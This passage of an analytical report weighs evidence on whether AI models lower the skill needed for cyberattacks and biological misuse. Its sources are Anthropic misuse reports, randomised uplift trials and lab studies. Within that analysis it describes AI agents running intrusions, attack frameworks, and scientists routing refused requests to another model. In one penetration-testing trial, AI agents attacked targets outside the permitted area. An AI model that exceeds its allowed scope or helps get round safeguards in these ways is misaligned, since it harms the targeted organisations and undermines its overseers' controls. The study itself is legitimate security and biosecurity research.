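According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able to program or fix the more complex parts of the ransomware without Claude. Claude let a person with basic skills make a packaged product, which buyers could then use without even those skills. If coding assistants increase the number of such sellers, they can also increase misuse by people who never use an AI model. But Anthropic gives no count of buyers or victims, so the case is evidence that the ransomware was available, but not that it did much harm.

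Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from what the seller asked Claude to do, but heavy use of AI is not always a sign of low skill. Another developer in the same report, a Russian speaker, knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude for most of the programming.

The report's largest hacking case is also ambiguous. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent ran commands inside victims' networks, sorted the stolen data and worked out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. But the criminal had also given it a file of preferred methods, which a complete beginner would be unlikely to have. Anthropic wrote that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team. This is mainly a rise in k, the number of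 attempts per person, in the formula M = N × a × w × k × s, whereas a lower skill threshold would raise a, the share of people able to try.

The report's clearest example of AI replacing skill is employment fraud rather than hacking. North Korean workers used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies, and they kept those jobs even though their questions to Claude suggest that they could not write basic code or a professional email on their own. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send.

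### Lone operators and downloadable frameworks

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In November 2025, Anthropic had reported on a suspected state-sponsored group that had built software around Claude to let the model carry out most stages of an intrusion by itself. By September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated was working this way.

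One reason is that people can now download such software. PentAGI, for example, is a publicly available framework that connects a model to hacking tools and guides it through the stages of an attack. Security professionals use frameworks like this to test their own defences. The state-sponsored group had to design its system, but a later user only has to install one, much as people could install XavierXiao's code instead of implementing the DreamBooth paper themselves.

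Anthropic describes several small operations that had large results. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software in the spring of 2026. The activist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. The campaign lasted a month, and the activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers instead of paying for the model.

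This activist worked alone but was not necessarily unskilled. They had a custom program for finding the stolen keys and, with Claude's help, exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic doesn't establish how much of this the activist could have done without AI. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the report were undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

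Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters provide better evidence of a lower skill threshold. They gave AI agents general goals, such as finding valuable data, and let the agents work out the details. Anthropic writes that the operators often may not have understood the systems they had entered. In one case, the attack went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

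Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they can't show how common such attackers are. Its statement that the campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier is its investigators' judgement, not a measurement. The company also has an interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps in making its models appear powerful. But it can read what attackers asked for, which police and victims usually can't.

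### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a much larger group for Anthropic, 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected them from a larger set of hacking-related bans that year because there was enough detail about what the users had done.

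For each account, they summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that Murray and colleagues also used. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

S = P + C + I

P describes the person behind the account, C is the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and I is the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, as Murray and colleagues do, so one zero makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add the factors to avoid this. In their example, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally creates a program that could spread from computer to computer. Multiplying would give a risk of zero because the user had no malicious intent, even though the model provided a dangerous amount of help. The disadvantage of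 adding is that the score only indicates how much a case should worry defenders and doesn't estimate the chance or cost of a successful attack.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

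Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. They point out, however, that the kind of help users wanted also changed:

| Activity | Change from first to second half |
|---|---|
| Looking up accounts inside a victim's systems | +8.9% |
| Automated copying of data out of a network | +6.2% |
| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Developing malware and other tools | −12% |

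The first two activities imply that the attacker is already inside a network. But the shift is weak evidence against the detection explanation, because it would also appear if the system had become better at spotting live intrusions. The researchers also conclude that more people are using AI for hacking, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected group can't establish that. Scoring a random sample of all hacking-related bans from each half-year would remove one source of bias, but it wouldn't correct for the change in detection.

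Skill had little to do with risk. When the researchers removed technical sophistication from the risk score, its correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a person used was about as weak a predictor (r = 0.27). The typical account used 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group.

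Skill should matter less if AI lets beginners do what used to require an expert, but the way accounts entered the study could also have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. If investigators looked closely at an account only when its user was plainly an expert or the requests were alarming, the sample would leave out clumsy users with fairly harmless requests. Skill and risk would then look less connected than they are among all misusers. The sample also excludes experts who avoided detection or saw no need for Claude. Without figures from before AI, nobody can tell whether the correlation of 0.28 is lower than it used to be.

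*AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Help Net Security's news summary of the study, has a title that overstates the findings. The study mostly records what people used Claude for, not whether their attacks succeeded. But Guru and colleagues say that more people with low or medium skill were using Claude during live operations in the second half of the year, which supports a weaker version of the title.

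### Why the interface made no difference

Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, and the rest used Claude's chat interface or the API. Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used only one of these.

Taken at face value, the result counts against the claim that packaging matters. All three interfaces give access to the same family of models, so the comparison holds capability roughly constant, whereas a product launch usually changes capability too. The agent that can run commands itself apparently didn't produce more dangerous accounts than the chat window, as one might have expected it to.

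However, the comparison concerns the average risk of an account, while packaging mostly affects how many people are able and willing to try. If an easier tool attracted ten times as many attackers, each as dangerous as before, the average score would stay the same. The 80% share for Claude Code could be a sign of such an influx, but only if ordinary users doing similar work chose it less often. They may not have, because people who hack with permission seem to like much the same tools as those who hack without it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Of the 159 who used AI for this work, most of them apparently in China, 54% mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, and only 9% mainly used a chat interface.

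Users also chose their own interface. If beginners tended to pick the agent because they needed it, while experts managed with chat, equal scores would mean that the agent had raised beginners to the experts' level. If experts preferred the agent, equal scores would suggest that it added little. Anthropic could check by comparing people of similar skill across interfaces, but with only about 170 accounts outside Claude Code (chat and the API together), the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

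Of the study's three interfaces, the API requires programming, Claude Code runs in a text window where users type commands, and the chat interface leaves the user to carry out the attack. None of them resembles a nudify website, so the study doesn't provide a basis for predicting what would happen if somebody offered hacking as a web page with one button.

Guru and colleagues expect another kind of packaging, software that links the stages of an attack together, to matter more. The state-sponsored group from November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. They attribute its score to the software of this kind that it had built around Claude. This explanation rests on one group, but if they are right, downloadable frameworks matter because they give the same advantage to people who could not have built the software.

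### Trials with chat assistants

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to those with some background in cybersecurity, tried to break into practice systems. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots.

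AI did not significantly increase the number of people who completed any of the three attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants.

An insignificant result doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the participants were novices, 40 in each group, and that about half completed the easiest attack. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

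±1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40) ≈ ±22 percentage points

Such a trial would often fail to detect a true gain of 18 points. Results on the harder attacks are less informative, because if nearly everybody fails, the completion rate can't show that AI helped some people get halfway.

AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave beginners some basic knowledge, the motivation to continue, or both. This could matter more outside a trial than the completion rates suggest, because many weakly motivated people would otherwise give up at the start. But the models' safeguards blocked requests from half of the participants with AI, which slowed them down.

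Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied novices on smaller tasks, so partial progress counted. In the study, 38 people made 101 attempts at eight tasks, using either code from mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a person with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than a person without it. The interval for this estimate, 46% to 72%, includes 50%, which would mean no difference.

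The weaker participants gained the most, and Che and colleagues estimate that AI code closed 47% of the gap between them and the best. Some of this gain may be luck, since people who do badly on one task usually do better on the next. Still, both trials suggest that the AI help available in 2025 benefited novices modestly, and neither found that it made them capable attackers.

### Trials with agents

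In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same practice systems to an agent, Claude Code with the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge from the earlier trial in under an hour, including those that had defeated almost all the human participants in eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave the agent plain instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and otherwise stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

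This is probably the best evidence that agents have lowered the skill threshold for hacking. The targets and tasks were the same, so an easier test can't explain the improvement. But the models were also newer, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from packaging them as agents. Testing the 2025 models as agents, or the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the two effects. Another limitation is that researchers gave the instructions, though Sperisen and colleagues argue that anybody able to install Claude Code could have done the same, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

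Nobody was monitoring the practice systems for intruders, either, as a security team might in a large company. Sperisen and colleagues therefore limit their main conclusion to systems whose owners haven't installed security updates. They consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can soon break into many of these systems, if they can't already.

Yu and colleagues set a more open-ended task, giving 40 people eight hours each to find weaknesses in a practice company network. The participants were not necessarily novices. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI, which was Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts scored each weakness by severity. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

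| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 65% | 15% | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted area | 75% | 10% | Yes |

Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average person using AI but never got past the outer part of the network. People could get it to continue when it stalled. When it reported that it had run out of options, one participant asked it to search more widely, and it later reached the internal systems. Another participant accepted a similar answer and stopped. Since persistence takes no expertise, the agent's failure to get further alone is only mildly reassuring.

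A participant without AI got the best score, so experts still had an advantage over most people using this model. The bottom row of the table shows a different risk. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on forbidden targets, compared with 8 by those without, and the agent itself started some of the 505. A beginner may know even less about what an agent is attacking.

One small study fits the idea that agents help people get started. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a computer science student who had never hacked anything as she used an agent framework for almost a year. They conclude that the framework made starting easier by giving her an overview and suggesting what to do. But she was one of the two researchers and had about six years' experience running computer systems.

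Reports on a Hack The Box contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without disagree about whether the agents helped less-skilled teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5%, so weaker teams seem to have gained most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. The contest wasn't an experiment, and the AI teams may have differed from the others in experience and enthusiasm, so it can't settle whether agents help beginners most.

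### The autumn of 2026

None of these trials measures how many people attack real systems. The most recent evidence on that comes from Britain and Japan.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with agent frameworks originally made for security testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise to easy access to these frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to hosted models. It named six frameworks, including PentAGI. Artex was attracting the most attention of the six, and attackers had reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

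The statement supports the view that packaging increases misuse, since the attackers were using downloadable products, but it gives less support to the idea that they were new or unskilled. According to Martin, the NCSC said that the frameworks didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. The frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, which helps experienced criminals attack more organisations even if no beginners use them. The NCSC also said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

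The agency gave no figures for the "marked rise" it reported, and the frameworks are easy to detect because they make so many attempts. Some of the increase may therefore come from existing attackers switching to a more recognisable tool. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements could be true if AI-assisted attacks were replacing older kinds, or if the increase became clear only in November.

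Japan has actual counts. Businesses there report breaches of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives its totals for unauthorised access. Dividing them by the number of days shows how sudden the rise was:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
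| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times the September rate and 15 times the average for the previous financial year. The true number of breaches was probably higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

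*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. The timing fits, since the NCSC also saw a rise beginning in September. But the commission's totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and they count reports rather than attacks. If hackers break into one company that stores data for a hundred others, all hundred may have to file a report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests this may have been happening on a large scale. News coverage could also have prompted companies to check their systems and find older breaches.

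A fivefold jump within weeks is too large to dismiss, and the spread of agent frameworks could plausibly explain part of it. But the reports don't identify the attackers, and a few experienced gangs using agents could have caused the same jump as thousands of beginners.

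## Biology assistance: advice is packaged, laboratory skill is not

An agent can carry out a whole computer attack by itself because every step takes place on a computer. In biology, software can produce a plan, but somebody still has to measure the liquids and keep the cells alive. A person can know a procedure without being able to perform it, and for an untrained person, lack of skill is often a bigger barrier than lack of knowledge, according to Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

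Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A manual can tell a beginner to throw away cells that look unhealthy, but someone who has never seen healthy cells may not recognise the difference. If the cells die, the beginner has to work out which of many small movements killed them.

A chat assistant packages written advice well, because it can find the relevant instructions, explain the jargon and answer questions at any hour. But its only information about the experiment is what the user thinks to type or photograph, and the user still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a nudify app produces the finished picture. An assistant could therefore greatly increase the number of people who can describe a laboratory procedure while barely increasing the number who can complete it.

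### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Active Site trial mentioned earlier, then the largest public trial of its kind. Its 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. All were new to laboratory work, and most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, so they were not necessarily new to biology.

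The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

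Three core tasks together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

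A plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
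| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because one low P-value among several tasks isn't very surprising.

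The better evidence that AI helped comes from partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, since a person who gets stuck early in a task misses all its later steps. Under a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI were also more likely to start a task at all, which resembles the "onboarding" that Aguirre and colleagues saw among novice hackers.

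### The effects the data still allow

The trial had only nine successes in total, so one or two lucky people could have changed the result. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). The second estimate favours AI even though fewer people in the AI group finished all three, because the model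 also uses data from the tasks in which that group did better.

The organisers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The survey's forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI.

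At the observed completion rates, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

Because so few novices succeeded, the trial gives a better estimate of how many can do the work than of how much AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the confidence interval doesn't rule that out. But four successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true completion rate of 27%. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%. The trial therefore shows that very few novices could complete this work in eight weeks, with or without AI.

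Even 5% doesn't mean that one novice in twenty could make a dangerous virus. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But participants in both groups couldn't ask another person for help, even in an online forum, and had only eight weeks, while a determined wrongdoer could take longer.

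### Much larger gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. They used eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, each typically doing one problem either with AI or without it.

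Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. At 5% accuracy there is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and at 18% there is one for every 4.6. The odds therefore rise about fourfold, while accuracy rises about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

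Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight question sets. On a test of practical virology problems, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts who used the internet but not AI. They also beat the experts on two of the other three sets with expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give the novices ample time. The written results also depend on only ten people, and some participants had tested language models before.

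Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it on the one set where it didn't help. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper containing the key information, which they suspect left AI little to add. If they are right, much of AI's value in that kind of task comes from finding the right source. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by the models may also have affected the result.

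The novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Evidently some novices rejected good answers or asked poor questions, so a chat assistant doesn't give novices full use of even the model's knowledge.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

A problem set contains complete questions, usually written by an expert in the right technical terms. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough for the AI to help. An expert can also spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI lost some confidence in it between weeks two and eight, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than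 any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

An even smaller laboratory study had a result more favorable to AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people in the AI group completed the three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results show less about what novices can do alone.

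While preparing the study, the researchers first let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could talk and receive video, expecting beginners to prefer this to text. These features did not make it an effective laboratory instructor. The volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Text from the newer o1 model seemed to solve the problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

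But lack of manual skill explains only part of the weak result in the Active Site trial. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND to re-examine the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked closely at the DNA task, which began with a step that people could complete entirely on a computer, choosing which of the supplied pieces to join and how. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 assembled the DNA successfully, so it looked as if most of them had failed at the laboratory work.

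Many of those 56 had ordered several pieces, including some wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people started the laboratory work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given incorrect advice.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that text can't help with laboratory work, since many of these novices failed because the written advice was wrong.

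The results for growing cells suggest the same thing. Experts had expected novices to find this hard, because it requires clean technique and an eye for healthy cells, but more than half of those with only internet access succeeded. Participants therefore did fairly well at a task that experts associated with tacit knowledge, but badly at the one that began with a computer puzzle. Drawing on their own and their SecureBio colleagues' experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell result partly supports them, but people who can do each basic task may still fail to do them all in sequence, as most participants in the trial did.

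The novices may also have used AI badly. Some hardly used it, and many never sent it a photo. Hong and colleagues note that heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which they regard as evidence against a simple link between using AI more and doing better. The evidence is weak because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit, and because people in trouble may ask AI for more help. A trial that trained one AI group for several weeks and another for four hours would answer the question better.

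### Newer models

All these trials used models from mid-2025 or earlier, whose errors affected the results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. The older models also handled poorly written questions much worse, which matters a great deal for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This inference is reasonable, but someone who gets a correct answer from a model may still fail to carry out the experiment.

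In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that evaluations had clearly placed its 2025 models below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. This statement reflects the company's uncertainty and does not measure uplift.

Recent benchmarks suggest models still have weaknesses in practical biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked AI agents to choose the next experiment at 20 decision points from real laboratory records. The agents saw the results available at the time but not what the scientists had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though tests with one-sentence hints suggested they had the necessary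 knowledge.

These scores probably understate how well the agents would do on ordinary laboratory decisions, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI solved too easily. The laboratory's decision also isn't always the only sensible one. But the results fit the problem novices had in the Active Site trial. An assistant may have the relevant knowledge but not use it until someone asks the right question, and novices often don't know what to ask.

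In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data instead of the carefully chosen images in published papers. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that professional scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

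A new laboratory trial could find a larger effect than one run a year or two earlier, so a researcher on the Active Site trial proposed, in his account for METR, running such trials about every six months, with quicker benchmarks in between. He argues that waiting for the next trial is acceptable only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, which isn't possible with open weights.

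### Chat interfaces to biological design software

Biologists also use specialised programs, for example to predict a protein's shape or plan how to assemble a piece of DNA. Many began as research code, but an AI agent can handle the installation, file formats and settings, so the user only has to describe the goal in ordinary language.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need both biological and programming knowledge, and leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate test in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled DNA. An AI can therefore do some of the manual laboratory work for a user who has access to such a robot, though this robot did one well-defined job rather than eight weeks of varied work.

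The closest evidence about non-specialists comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose study included tasks from the same benchmark. On one task, biology novices with AI scored 78% on average, while those with only the internet scored 17%, the largest gain in the study. However, all these participants could already program, so they lacked only the biology expertise. The result is good evidence that AI can help programmers use biological software, but not that it can do the same for people who can't program.

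Companies and universities now offer this kind of help as a product. Moran reports in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* that scientists developed Biomni, a research assistant that began at Stanford University, in response to the growing mass of specialised tools, papers and data. Hong and colleagues mention its newer version, Biomni Lab, as an example of a product that makes far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Such errors held back many participants in the DNA task.

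*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes ten specialists using a similar product, Anthropic's Claude Science, on their own data. Spatial biologists study where in a tissue different cells and molecules are found. The subscription cost $100 a month, and the users could check the agent's explanations, its code and comments from a second AI that looked for errors. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. It also provides little evidence about novices, who would see the same explanations and code but might not be able to judge them.

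A better interface makes it easier to design a molecule with software. Making the molecule still takes materials and laboratory work, and companies that sell synthetic DNA may screen orders.

### Help for people who already have the skill

If AI mainly supplies knowledge, it may most help people who already have laboratory skill but lack knowledge of a particular field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to gain the knowledge they lack. Someone with ten years' experience in one kind of laboratory knows how to handle cells, can describe a failed experiment precisely and is likely to notice when advice makes no sense. The Active Site trial deliberately excluded such people.

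Two past cases give some support to this concern. The FBI attributed the deadly 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a government biodefence scientist. Trained people also led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, but it failed, so scientific training does not guarantee success.

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber trained people. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 of a country's 100 million adults have relevant laboratory training. If the same tiny share of each group wanted to cause mass harm, the untrained people who wanted to would outnumber the trained ones by about a thousand to one. Trained people would be the greater danger only if each was more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. That may well be true today, when a novice's chance of completing the whole process is close to zero. But if AI raised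 that chance to even a small fraction of an expert's, the novices' numbers could begin to outweigh the difference in skill.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they call for different tests. Trained people can probably make use of a better model sooner than novices can, so a laboratory trial with novices gives late warning of the danger from trained people. Trials with experts would give earlier warning, but they are harder to run. The METR account points out that teams of experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is original research. One solution would be to have each expert do one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, then compare the results.

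Anthropic's five published cases of possible biological misuse all involve working scientists. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Their research could have led to better medicines or vaccines, but also to more dangerous biological agents. Several of the scientists had links to state or military research, and all got around controls meant to keep people in their regions from using Claude.

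The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safety filters had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much newer model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. In a third, developers had built a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. They later changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's model, so the scientists didn't have to know how to get around the restrictions themselves.

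In the remaining two cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify molecules with both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic's filters mostly did not block this work, because the company had built them to stop novices from recreating known weapons, not to assess the purpose of original research. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

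These cases show that trained people use AI for research with dangerous potential, and that some go to considerable trouble to do so. They don't show that Claude enabled anyone to do something they couldn't have done otherwise, and Anthropic does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. No novices appear in the cases, but some may have tried, since Anthropic selected the cases and its filters may have stopped less experienced people at the first request. Anthropic usually can't see what the scientists did afterwards in their laboratories.

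## App stores, search engines and advertising

Somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate only has to find a tool that works, whereas a novice in biology needs a laboratory. Apple and Google run the two main phone app stores, Google also runs the leading search engine, and Meta sells adverts on Facebook and Instagram. These companies have a lot of influence over whether a person without technical skill comes across a nudify tool, trusts it enough to upload a photo, and can pay for it easily.

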